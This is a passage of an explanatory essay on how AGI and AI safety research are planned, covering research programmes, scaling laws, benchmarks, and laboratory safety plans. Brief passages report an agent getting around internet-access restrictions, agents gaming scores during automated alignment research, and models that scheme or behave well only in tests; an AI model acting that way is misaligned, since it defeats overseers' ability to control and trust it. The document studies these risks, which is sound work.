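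Gruetzemacher and Paradice preferred a network of possible paths. In scenario network mapping, about 20 people spend several days linking 30 to 50 possible developments by cause and effect. Ordinary scenario planning uses two to eight developments. A fuzzy cognitive map also gives each link a strength. If "cheaper computing" has a value of 0.8 and its link to "longer training runs" has a weight of 0.5, it contributes 0.4 to the value of longer training runs. The model then adds other influences and rescales the total. The organisers could also collect opinions from hundreds of experts in repeated rounds, or build a public wiki of proposed designs.

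The 2009 group could have used a network, which can show rival routes on one chart. But Gruetzemacher and Paradice's best evidence for the new methods was that the old one had failed. This is weak evidence because the participants disagreed about how to build AGI, and a better chart would have recorded their disagreement without resolving it.

### Three research plans

Individual groups can avoid the problem by committing to their own route. Three such programmes differ in how much they settle in advance.

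| Programme | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alberta Plan | Agents learn continually from their own experience, by methods that benefit from more computing power | Most of the algorithms, and the details of the later steps |
| LeCun's architecture | The main parts of the system, and prediction in abstract terms | How to build and train many of the parts, and in what order |
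| Scaling | Training large neural networks with ever more data and computing power | Which abilities will appear, and whether AGI also needs new ideas |

In *The Alberta Plan for AI Research*, Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski (2022) set out twelve steps for the next five to ten years. They called the steps provisional but expected their overall vision to stay fairly stable. In that vision, an agent receives observations and a numerical reward, and learns to act in ways that increase its total reward. It learns at every moment of its existence, with no special training period. Today's language models, by contrast, do most of their learning before release.

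The first step shows how the plan works. A simple program predicts a number by multiplying each input by a weight and adding the results. After each prediction it changes weight *i* by

αᵢ × (y* − y) × xᵢ

where y* is the correct answer, y is the prediction, xᵢ is the input after rescaling and αᵢ is the step size. Suppose the prediction is 2 too low and two inputs both equal 1. If the useful input has a step size of 0.1 and the irrelevant one 0.001, their weights change by 0.2 and 0.002. Normally an expert picks one step size for all the inputs. Sutton and his co-authors want the program to learn a separate one for each, so that it gradually finds out which inputs matter.

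Later steps repeat the exercise with inputs the program creates, then with actions, then with planning. Step 8 combines most of these abilities in a first prototype. By step 11, the agent sets its own subtasks and discards those that don't help it plan, and in step 12 it makes another agent or a person more capable. The plan orders the steps to bring out each hard issue early, in the simplest setting where it arises.

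The Alberta Plan for AI Research acknowledges that researchers can't build a complete system without the core abilities, but can't know which abilities it needs until they have built one. The Alberta researchers therefore work on parts and whole systems at the same time and accept some wasted effort. The plan's steps have no dates or criteria for completion, so an outside funder would find it hard to tell when one is finished.

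The plan's period ends somewhere between 2027 and 2032. After DeepMind closed its Alberta office, Sutton planned a non-profit to carry out the work, according to Taproot Edmonton's *Alberta AI pioneer plans new research institute in Edmonton* (2023). In September 2023, the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii) announced that he had also begun a partnership on AGI with the programmer John Carmack. In 2024, Dohare and colleagues, including Sutton, showed in *Nature* that standard neural networks gradually lose their ability to learn when new tasks keep arriving, and that resetting a few little-used units prevents this. This advances the plan's early steps, but step 11 is still far off. In 2025, Pilarski was still presenting the plan as a roadmap to AGI on the podcast Eye on A.I.

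In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, started with a design for the finished system. It is built around a world model, which predicts what will happen next and what each possible action would lead to. The model predicts an abstract summary of the future and leaves out unpredictable detail. Given a video of a car nearing a junction, it should predict where the car will go but not how every leaf on the trees will move. LeCun and Manyika (2026) discuss a similar case in fluid dynamics, where an engineer may need only the lift and drag on a wing and can skip the detailed simulation.

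LeCun told ZDNET, in *Meta's AI guru LeCun*, that he was in effect saying "we need to build rockets" and giving the basic principles but not the details. He called his paper a working document and posted it for comments. The paper works backwards from what an intelligent machine would need, much as *Whole Brain Emulation* did, but without estimates of cost or timing.

Parts of the architecture now work. Assran and colleagues at Meta trained V-JEPA 2 (2025) on more than a million hours of video and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. The model could plan how a robot arm should pick up and move objects in laboratories it had not been trained in. This is much less than the general planner LeCun described in 2022. LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to start a company that builds world models. In September 2026 he still called language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence,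 according to Alliancy's "For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence".

### What scaling laws let planners predict

The scaling programme has no single founding document. Its planners rely on scaling laws, which are formulas for how prediction error, or loss, falls as models grow. Laboratories had found by 2020 that this fall was regular.

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), fitted the formula

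L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. The amount of computation is roughly 6 × N × D. Their own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives a loss of about 1.94. Multiplying both by ten takes a hundred times as much computation and lowers the loss to about 1.81.

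A company can use such a formula to decide how to split a budget between a larger model and more data, and to estimate the loss before paying for the training run. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes accurately predicting GPT-4's final loss from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of its computing power. Developers of weapon systems rarely had anything comparable. Klein's engine developers often had to spend a third to a half of the total before they knew which engines would be good.

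The formulas are less exact than they look. Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, refitted the DeepMind formula in 2024 and got different coefficients. With the new coefficients, the same hundredfold increase lowers the loss from about 1.97 to 1.89, a drop about 30 percent smaller than with DeepMind's.

The bigger difficulty is knowing what a model with a lower loss will be able to do. A fall from 1.94 to 1.81 means that the model's typical probability for the correct next token rises from about 14 to 16 percent. The formula does not predict whether a model at 1.81 can debug a program or design an experiment. OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's success on a set of programming problems fairly well from smaller models, but found other abilities hard to predict. On one test of reasoning about past decisions, larger models had been doing worse than smaller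 ones, and GPT-4 reversed the trend.

Steady improvement can also look sudden on a test. If a task has ten steps and the model must get all of them right, raising its accuracy on each step from 80 to 95 percent raises its success on the whole task from 11 to 60 percent. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that many apparent jumps in ability come from this kind of scoring. Their argument helps explain the jumps, but to predict one, a planner would still have to know which steps a future task involves and how accuracy on each step depends on the loss.

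By late 2026 scaling was well ahead of the other two programmes on published tests. Scaling now also includes training models by rewarding successful work and letting them compute for longer before answering, but the formula above covers neither. The best score on an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 167 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's pages "AI capabilities progress has sped up" and "GPT-6 Astra".

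### OpenAI's dated targets

On a livestream in October 2025, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted that AI would be able to work at the level of a research intern by September 2026, as The Information reported, and do more advanced AI research by March 2028.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, announced that the company had met the first target, a research intern, by its own measurements. It defines a research intern as a system that people can direct to do clearly specified research, including work that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Heaven's *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (2026) had given much the same definition in March, so the company doesn't seem to have loosened it at the last minute. But the definition doesn't include a success rate, so outsiders can't check whether the system met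 it.

OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether its researchers' agents had succeeded, on tasks where it could find out the true outcome. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The definition allows for human direction, but this result suggests that the system needs a good deal of supervision, even on tasks shorter than the "few days" in the target.

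By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* cautions that this shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Each researcher was also running more experiments, but the company had more computing power too. Agents still did very little high-level planning. If agents did 60 percent of the work ten times as fast and the rest took as long as before, research overall would go about 2.2 times as fast.

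An outside test was less encouraging. In "Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?" (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents research questions from two unpublished papers. Agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a general success rate, but the test is a useful check because the judges knew the problems well and did not work for Anthropic.

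OpenAI's goal for 2028 is an automated AI researcher that can work under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment, the problem of making AI reliably pursue what people intend. Heaven quotes Pachocki describing something larger, "a whole research lab in a data center". Neither description specifies what the system would have to discover, how often it would have to succeed or who would decide.

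In late September OpenAI said it would pause training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on internet access ("OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs", Press Trust of India). A long pause could delay the 2028 system even if the technical work went well. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. "OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released" (The Next Web, October 2026) adds that the results without computer-checked proofs could contain errors. The manuscripts are evidence of sustained work in a field where a computer can often verify the answer, whereas AI experiments usually take more judgement to assess.

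### Tests that models soon passed

Benchmarks avoid some of these problems, because someone outside the company can write the questions and set the score in advance. ARC-AGI-3, from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, puts a system into unfamiliar game-like environments that people can solve without instructions. It resembles the video-game test from the 2009 workshop. Gruetzemacher and Paradice thought that progress in games had cast doubt on about 44 percent of the workshop's map by 2019, though they warned against treating such figures as realistic measures of progress. Yet when ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5 percent. The earlier game-playing programs had usually practised far more than a person would, while ARC-AGI-3 also measures how efficiently a system learns.

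That gap closed quickly. In "OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3" (September 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reports a score of 62.7 percent with its standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. The score was 99.9 percent with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. OpenAI said its model had saturated the test. The foundation treats 62.7 percent as the fair comparison with other models, and says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI.

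FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems, followed a similar course. The best score was about 5 percent in July 2025. According to QbitAI's "The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!", Astra scored 97.6 percent in September 2026 and then solved the last problem no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. The two scores aren't strictly comparable because Epoch corrected the benchmark in between. Epoch's June 2026 page "FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)" reports that the update addressed errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems.

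METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, designed a measure that should be harder to exhaust. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, then fits a curve to a model's success on tasks of different lengths. The model's time horizon is the length at which the curve gives it a 50 percent chance of success. In a simple version,

chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a person would take, h is the horizon and b sets how fast success falls. If h is 16 hours and b is 1, the model has an 80 percent chance on a four-hour task and a 20 percent chance on a 64-hour one. Someone who needs reliable work should therefore plan around a much shorter time than the headline figure.

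METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. In "Time Horizon 1.1" (January 2026), METR estimated horizons of about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, and found that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. A correction in March reduced recent values by up to 20 percent. By May, METR could say only that the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours. "Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models" (METR, May 2026) calls measurements above that length unreliable with the current tasks. The set has so few long tasks that the point where success falls to half lies beyond most of the data. Writing longer tasks would help, but timing people on week-long projects is slow and expensive.

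### Can benchmarks still guide the work?

These tests can be useful even if none of them defines AGI. A general system should be able to pass ARC-AGI-3, so a score of 0.5 percent in March was good evidence that the models tested lacked something, even though they did well on other tests. A high score is weaker evidence of success, because a system could pass and still fail at most jobs. The tests also let groups with different methods compare results, which Adams and colleagues considered the main value of a shared list of tasks. A planner who recorded in 2025 which scores to expect, and by when, could now check how far off the forecast was.

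Lehman and Stanley's argument about deceptive goals gives the strongest reason for caution. An algorithm for setting step sizes and a model that predicts how objects move would both score zero on FrontierMath. A funder who ranked programmes by today's benchmarks would therefore choose scaling over the Alberta Plan and LeCun's architecture at every review, whether or not scaling leads to AGI. The broad gains from scaling count in its favour, since a method heading for a dead end would be less likely to improve at games, mathematics and programming together. But all these tests reward self-contained tasks with clear answers, so they may all miss the same weaknesses.

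A fixed test also becomes less useful once developers can aim at it. They may train on similar problems or design a harness around the test, and the score then depends partly on human help, which Brundage wanted to count separately. Replacing saturated tests with harder ones keeps testing useful for finding weaknesses, but it leaves no fixed threshold that people can agree would count as AGI.

OpenAI could still make its March 2028 target a better milestone than its first target by publishing a required success rate and a limit on human intervention. Outside scientists could also keep a set of research questions secret until the test, then judge the results without knowing which came from people. OpenAI would have to set these terms well before 2028, while it doesn't yet know whether its system will meet them.

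## Plans for AI safety research without a known solution

Participants in the 2009 workshop could list jobs that a finished AGI should be able to do, but nobody has an equally direct test of whether such a system is safe. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers can't put an advanced AI where it could do serious harm and then watch whether it does. Alignment researchers therefore rely on proxy measures, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and have to judge how much they can infer from the results about the advanced AI.

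Some failures may also appear only in more capable systems. Current models often write that they intend to cheat, or cheat so clumsily that people notice. A model that could recognise a test and behave well until it ended would pass. A safety method can therefore look reliable for years and then fail on the first model for which it matters.

Safety researchers don't control their deadline, because it depends on when companies that are racing each other release powerful AI. A method for controlling a powerful AI may be useless if it arrives a year after a company releases that AI, whereas a fusion project that finishes ten years late still provides electricity.

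### Planning for several levels of difficulty

Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) starts from the company's uncertainty about how hard it is to make AI safe. In an optimistic scenario, existing methods such as training on human feedback are largely enough. In an intermediate scenario, catastrophe is a real possibility, but a large scientific effort can prevent it. In a pessimistic scenario, nobody can reliably control a system more capable than people, and Anthropic's job would be to gather evidence of this and warn the world not to build such a system.

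A planner can use such scenarios to see where effort changes the outcome. Suppose the easy case has a 60 percent chance, the intermediate one 30 percent and the hard one 10 percent. Better training methods might raise the chance of a good outcome from 95 to 97 percent in the easy case, which adds 1.2 percentage points overall. Raising it from 30 to 50 percent in the intermediate case would add 6 points, although this case is half as likely. In the hard case the methods do almost nothing, but convincing evidence of danger could still persuade developers to stop.

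Planners may not learn until late which scenario is true. Anthropic acknowledged that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist.

Google DeepMind's plan relies on stated assumptions about how AI will develop. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) gives four of them and explains how each shaped the plan.

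| Assumption | Consequence for the plan |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing fundamental stops AI at human level | People can't supervise it alone, so AI has to help |
| Powerful AI by 2030 is plausible | Prefer methods that developers can add quickly to present training |
| AI may speed up AI research, which then speeds up further | AI may have to do more of the safety work |
| Ability won't jump far without a large increase in computing power or research effort | Test methods on each generation, and plan only for the next few |

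The plan depends heavily on the last assumption. That assumption concerns the size of each step in computing power and research, not how long the step takes, so the rapid rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores during 2026 doesn't refute it. But rapid steps leave a laboratory little time to act on what it learns from each generation. Shah and colleagues also leave the novel risks of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) to future work.

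One plan for AI safety research has two lines of defence against misalignment. Developers first try to train a model that has no harmful aims, then restrict and monitor it as if it were an untrusted employee. But the two defences may fail together, because a model deceptive enough to get through training might also deceive the monitors.

### Working backwards from a safe end state

Sam Bowman, a safety researcher at Anthropic, started from what success would require. *The Checklist* (2024) assumes that AI that can replace people in any remote job is possible and will probably arrive this decade. Before then, Bowman wants developers to learn to train such systems well, protect them from theft, and build safeguards that work even if a system is trying to cause harm. Under his plan, the systems then do much of the remaining safety research. The core problems of alignment have to be fully solved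 before AI becomes broadly superhuman. By that point, he expects governments to be heavily involved and Anthropic to have made most of its important decisions.

Working backwards puts tasks such as security on the list early, which a plan built around promising research topics might not do. But the list also includes "solve alignment", much as a list for fusion would include "confine the fuel". Solving alignment is a requirement for which Bowman can't yet name a method.

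The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Paths and Waystations in AI Safety* (2025), accepts two end states. The better one is to get the main benefits of superintelligence without losing control of it. The other is to avoid losing control by giving up some of those benefits. He pictures each developer as having a capability frontier, the most powerful AI it has built, and a safety range, the most powerful AI it could build safely. The frontier has to stay inside the range, and three "security factors" help to keep it there:

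- *Safety progress* extends the range, for example through better training or tighter limits on what an AI can do.
- *Risk evaluation* estimates where the frontier and the range are, and where the next model would fall.
- *Capability restraint* stops or slows development that would go outside the range.

Carlsmith compares developing AI safely to exploring a dark cave coated in toxic slime. The explorer has a lamp that melts the slime, a weak torch, and the ability to stand still, which represent making AI safer, assessing its risks, and restraining its development. Most laboratory plans concentrate on the first two. Including restraint makes it easier to see that developers can seek more time, though one cautious developer gains little if its rivals carry on.

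He then lists intermediate goals, or waystations, that would make the rest of the work easier. They include a global pause, AI that does alignment research, much better tools for looking inside models, and "enhanced human labor" such as brain emulations. These goals depend on one another. For example, human brain emulation is probably decades away, so anyone who chooses it as a waystation almost certainly needs a very long pause first.

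### A bet on formal guarantees

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government funder modelled partly on DARPA, backed a programme called Safeguarded AI under David Dalrymple. The programme aimed to have AI produce solutions along with mathematical evidence that they were safe. For an electricity grid, for example, experts would write a model of the grid and a precise statement of unacceptable outcomes, such as a blackout. An AI would then propose a way to run the grid and prove that, according to the model, the chance of a blackout stayed below a set limit. A "gatekeeper" would reject any proposal without such a proof.

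The proof is only as reliable as its model of the world. If nobody has thought of some way the grid can fail, the model omits it and the proof doesn't cover it. The approach therefore works best in systems that engineers already understand well.

The programme had three parts: mathematical tools, AI systems that could use them, and applications. ARIA set a deadline of 1 October 2025 for bids for the main phase of the second part, which would run from 2026 to the end of 2027 (ARIA, 2025). Eight weeks after that deadline, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) announced that the agency would no longer invest in specialised AI systems and would expand the mathematical tools instead, because general AI models had improved faster than expected. In 2026 it also shifted the applications towards cybersecurity. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme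 from the start, took over as director. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes the new aim as a broader toolkit for mathematical assurance.

Dropping part of a plan is sensible when outsiders are about to do it better, and a small agency with a strong programme director can make that change quickly. But ARIA changed course because other people's AI improved, and its original bet that formal guarantees can protect something as complicated as a national grid remains untested.

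### Superalignment

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set a goal of solving, by July 2027, the problem of controlling AI much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team. To meet the four-year deadline, they planned to build a trustworthy AI alignment researcher of roughly human ability and use it to solve the rest of the problem, according to AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). They would test their methods by deliberately training misaligned models and seeing whether the methods caught them.

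OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured up to that point, to be used over four years. Because the amount was fixed, it would shrink to 2 percent of the total if OpenAI's computing power grew tenfold. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never received even that allocation.

Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company dissolved their Superalignment team less than a year into its four-year plan. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The announcement of the plan had set a final date but no dates for intermediate results, and outsiders had no way to enforce the promise of resources. The team's end is therefore better evidence about commitments inside a company than about whether AI can do alignment research.

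The team did publish one influential way to study the problem. Future people will have to supervise AI more capable than themselves, so the researchers had a weak model supervise a stronger one. They measured the performance gap recovered:

(strong model trained by the weak one − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct answers − weak model)

Suppose a weak model scores 60 and a strong model would score 90 if trained on correct answers. If the strong model scores 81 when trained on the weak model's answers, it has recovered 70 percent of the gap. Anthropic later had AI agents try to increase this percentage. It concluded that automating research was already practical for problems with a gradable outcome, and that designing good tests was becoming the main bottleneck. The agents also found ways to cheat that the researchers had not anticipated.

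### What automated researchers achieved in 2026

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave agents a broader task. The agents, based on Claude Opus 4.8, had to train small open models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour. Each run worked as follows:

1. Four agents survey the existing research on one kind of failure.
2. Five others propose training methods, and each writes a short paper describing its method before seeing any result.
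3. A monitor reads the code and rejects it if it uses test data or copies a stronger model's answers.
4. The agent trains the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
5. A separate program scores the model on three to five safety tests and on three tests of general ability.
6. The agents share their results and try again, for up to 48 hours.

A method's score on each test is the share of the gap it closes between the untrained model and a perfect result. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores, which is more sensitive than an ordinary average to a low score on any one test. A method that closes 80, 80 and 10 percent of the gap on three tests has an ordinary average of 57 percent but a geometric mean of 40 percent.

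| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed by the best method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States what it privately knows to be false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it is reading | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
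| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert action for needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently without knowing | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

The best methods also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen, for all ten failures, and kept working on models up to 4.7 times as large. This is good evidence that the agents had done more than memorise the tests.

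Twenty-eight safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method, and their ideas covered seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher. But the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after submitting them, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't a direct comparison. In a fairer comparison, agents did no better when they started from a human idea than when they chose their own.

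The check on general ability was also loose. It disqualified methods only for clear losses, and a model could lose about 11 to 13 points before failing. All ten winning methods lowered scores for following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The method that did best on reward hacking lost 10 points on school mathematics problems.

The monitors caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents had resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a higher score by luck, and none of the winning methods came from cheating. However, *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, which describes three projects at the research organisation Arcadia Impact, reports that each run left a couple of hundred sets of code changes full of jargon, and that researchers who read the logs often came away with a wrong impression of what had happened.

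Chen and colleagues also ran a test closer to Superalignment's plan, in which Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised that version's score on a simulated audit to 65 percent. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, scores 72 percent. However, the early version had already had some alignment training, and the two models were very close in ability, at 156 and 158 on Epoch AI's index. Superalignment's plan would need a long chain of such steps to work, with each model correctly judging the next.

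### Research that is hard to check

Tests already existed for all ten failures in this study. Bowkis and colleagues object that important parts of alignment research have no such tests. Someone has to decide whether an honesty test measures honesty, and whether there is enough evidence to release the next model. They call these "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks" because they have no clear criteria and people make systematic errors in judging them.

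Their argument holds even if the AI sabotages nothing. If people reward the AI for research that looks right to them, training removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. AI may also make kinds of mistakes that no person would, or rely on arguments that no person can follow. Later experiments expose such errors in other fields, but in AI safety they might come to light only after a company has released a dangerous system.

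Even correct papers can add up to a wrong conclusion. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a new model is scheming, meaning that it covertly pursues a hidden aim. Ten studies test it, each with an 80 percent chance of a reassuring result if the model is honest and a 40 percent chance if it is scheming. If all ten are reassuring and their errors are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 1 in 4,000. But if there is a 10 percent chance that all ten rest on the same mistaken assumption, which would let a scheming model pass as often as an honest one, the chance of scheming falls only to about 1 in 40. An AI workforce could make this worse, because its members share the same training. In Chen's study, 98 percent of the methods proposed for sycophancy used the same basic approach.

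In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith separates empirical alignment research, which resembles ordinary science, from conceptual research, which people evaluate mainly by thinking about it. He wants to automate the empirical part first. The resulting AI researchers could then run a huge number of experiments on how to evaluate conceptual work, including ways to break hard judgements into easier ones and to detect scheming. He also argues that the first safe AI researcher should be no harder to build than a safe superintelligence, so people who think they could build a safe superintelligence without AI help should expect this path to work too.

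Bowkis and colleagues agree that such experiments are worth doing. They suggest using questions that experts can answer but non-experts can't judge, so that someone knows the right answer. But they point out that breaking up a hard judgement leaves smaller judgements to make, and that existing methods can't properly combine answers whose errors are related.

Time is a further difficulty, and Carlsmith says he has no fancy response to it. Suppose AI makes easily checked research ten times as fast and leaves the rest at its old speed. If 30 percent of alignment research is hard to check, alignment research overall becomes 2.7 times as fast. If only 10 percent of capabilities research is hard to check, it becomes 5.3 times as fast. These percentages are invented, but if a larger share of alignment research is in fact hard to check, automation will widen the gap between the two unless developers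 hold back capabilities research or reserve more of their AI labour for safety. Carlsmith therefore still thinks capability restraint is extremely important.

### How interpretability research changed its plan

Looking inside a model might avoid some of these problems, because a model that hides its aims in conversation may still represent them internally. Interpretability researchers try to find out what computations a neural network performs. For years, many hoped to reverse-engineer whole networks.

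In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set a target for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. He expected something like a full brain scan for AI within five to ten years, but thought extremely powerful systems might arrive in 2026 or 2027. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features, or internal patterns linked to concepts, in one medium-sized model, but Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion.

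The target is hard to check, because nobody can count the problems that a tool has missed. Researchers can instead plant a problem and test whether others find it. Earlier in 2025, an Anthropic team trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four other teams to find it. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. The successful teams could also search the training data, so the exercise doesn't show how much the interpretability tools contributed.

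Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had lost confidence in the larger aim. In March 2025 it reported that sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for finding features, were worse at detecting harmful requests than a much simpler method. That December, Nanda and his colleagues argued in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that researchers should start from a problem that matters for safety, choose a measurable proxy task, and try the simplest method first. If asking the model a few questions reveals a planted secret as well as an elaborate tool does, researchers do not yet have a good reason to use the tool.

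Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, defended the original aim the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argued that truly understanding how a model works can distinguish between explanations that predict the same behaviour, such as honesty and a convincing imitation of it, and is more likely to carry over to future models that work differently. He also denied that ambitious work lacks feedback. His team had trained networks in which most connection weights are zero, then looked for the smallest part that could perform a task by itself. These parts were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary networks of similar ability, although his team's networks were far smaller than commercial models.

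The disagreement is partly about how soon powerful AI will arrive. If it is two years away, a detector that works on current models is worth more than a theory that takes ten years to develop. Nanda's approach also protects researchers from admiring explanations that turn out to be useless. But if the worst failures appear only in more capable models, today's proxy tasks can't include them, and a funder who ranks projects by those tasks may stop funding the work that would have caught them. Supporting both approaches makes sense, since a small ambitious programme costs little compared with training a large model.

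### One plan or many agendas

Some people working on AI safety want the whole field to agree on one public plan. They argue that AI would not be safe even if every current project succeeded, because, for example, a developer could refuse to use a perfect training method. They think a shared plan would expose such gaps, reduce duplicated work and help newcomers choose what to do. They accept that the first version would be badly flawed, but expect that visible flaws would attract people to fix them.

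The actual field is far from this. In its 2025 *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety*, Arb Research describes dozens of agendas, and records how each is supposed to help and how difficult a version of the problem it targets. These are a few of them:

| Agenda | How it is supposed to help | Difficulty targeted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Iterative alignment | Adjust models by training on their outputs | Average |
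| Monitoring written reasoning | Catch bad intentions in what a model writes before it acts | Average |
| Non-agentic "Scientist AI" | Get scientific benefits, and a check on other AI, from a system that doesn't act | Pessimistic |
| Control | Get useful work from AI that may be resisting its safeguards | Worst case |
| Debate | Have AI systems expose each other's false arguments | Worst case |
| Agent foundations | Develop the mathematics of what an aligned agent would be | Worst case |

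The review has about 800 links, up from about 300 in 2024 and 200 in 2023, though the reviewers say they also searched harder. They spent only about two hours on each entry and don't claim to be specialists, so the review is more useful for finding research than for judging whether it works.

Research effort is less varied than the list of agendas. Arb Research estimates that iterative alignment alone occupies more than 500 full-time workers "in some sense", and most of the industry funds it. The review lists about a dozen assumptions behind this approach, including that progress is fairly smooth and that deception is hard for models without practice. If ten such assumptions were all necessary and each independently had a 90 percent chance of being true, the chance that all ten were true would be only 35 percent. Companies would pay for this work anyway, because it makes their products better,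 so independent funders can do more good by supporting agendas for the harder cases.

That supports coordination, but of a looser kind than a single plan. The chip industry could follow one roadmap because everyone agreed on a measure of progress and roughly on the next step. Alignment researchers disagree about both, and under a central plan written in 2023, most of the money might well have gone to a route that looked outdated by 2025, as ARIA's second technical area did. Independent agendas also give some protection against a shared mistake, provided they rest on different assumptions.

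A public map of gaps and dependencies would keep most of the benefits. Each group could state what its work assumes, what it would contribute if it succeeded, and what others would still have to do. Unlike rival fusion reactors, many safety methods can work together. For example, one team's monitor can guard a model that another team trained. Someone still has to test the combinations, but a funder who looks at one agenda at a time has little reason to pay for that.

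## Dates, capability levels and evidence as triggers in AI safety plans

A laboratory with a list of safety tasks also has to decide when to move from one step to the next. It can set a date, as OpenAI did when it gave its Superalignment team four years. It can act when a model reaches a level of ability chosen in advance, called a capability threshold. Or it can refuse to continue until it has evidence that a safeguard works.

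| Trigger | What the planner has to know in advance | How it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Date | Roughly when the danger will arrive and how long the work will take | The danger comes early, or the planner keeps moving the deadline |
| Capability threshold | Which ability is dangerous, how to test for it and how long the safeguard takes to build | The tests miss the ability, or models reach it before the safeguard is ready |
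| Evidence | What could go wrong and how much proof would be enough | Harm comes from something nobody listed, or a model behaves well only in tests |

### Anthropic's dated goals

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals with deadlines. The table shows the main goals that Anthropic had set by May and where they stood on 19 October.

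| Goal | Deadline | Position on 19 October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prototypes of extreme security measures | 15 May, later 30 September 2026 | "Broadly achieved", though other work came before physical security |
| Policy proposals for managing AI risks | 1 July 2026 | Met, in Anthropic's view, by a framework it published |
| Checks that training follows Claude's Constitution, a description of how the model should behave | 1 October 2026 | Partly done, then retired |
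| An automated system that finds more holes in its safeguards than outside testers do | 1 January 2027 | Completed early |
| Automated investigation of attempts at misuse | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Central records of all critical AI development, which AI searches for threats | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Broad improvements in security | 1 July 2027 | Open, with two areas added |

Anthropic hopes the list will act as a "forcing function" that gets its departments to work together. The goals are not binding, and Anthropic calls them "subject to change". It promises only to try not to weaken a goal just because the company can't meet it. In May it postponed the security prototypes ten days before they were due so that the same people could work on broader security improvements.

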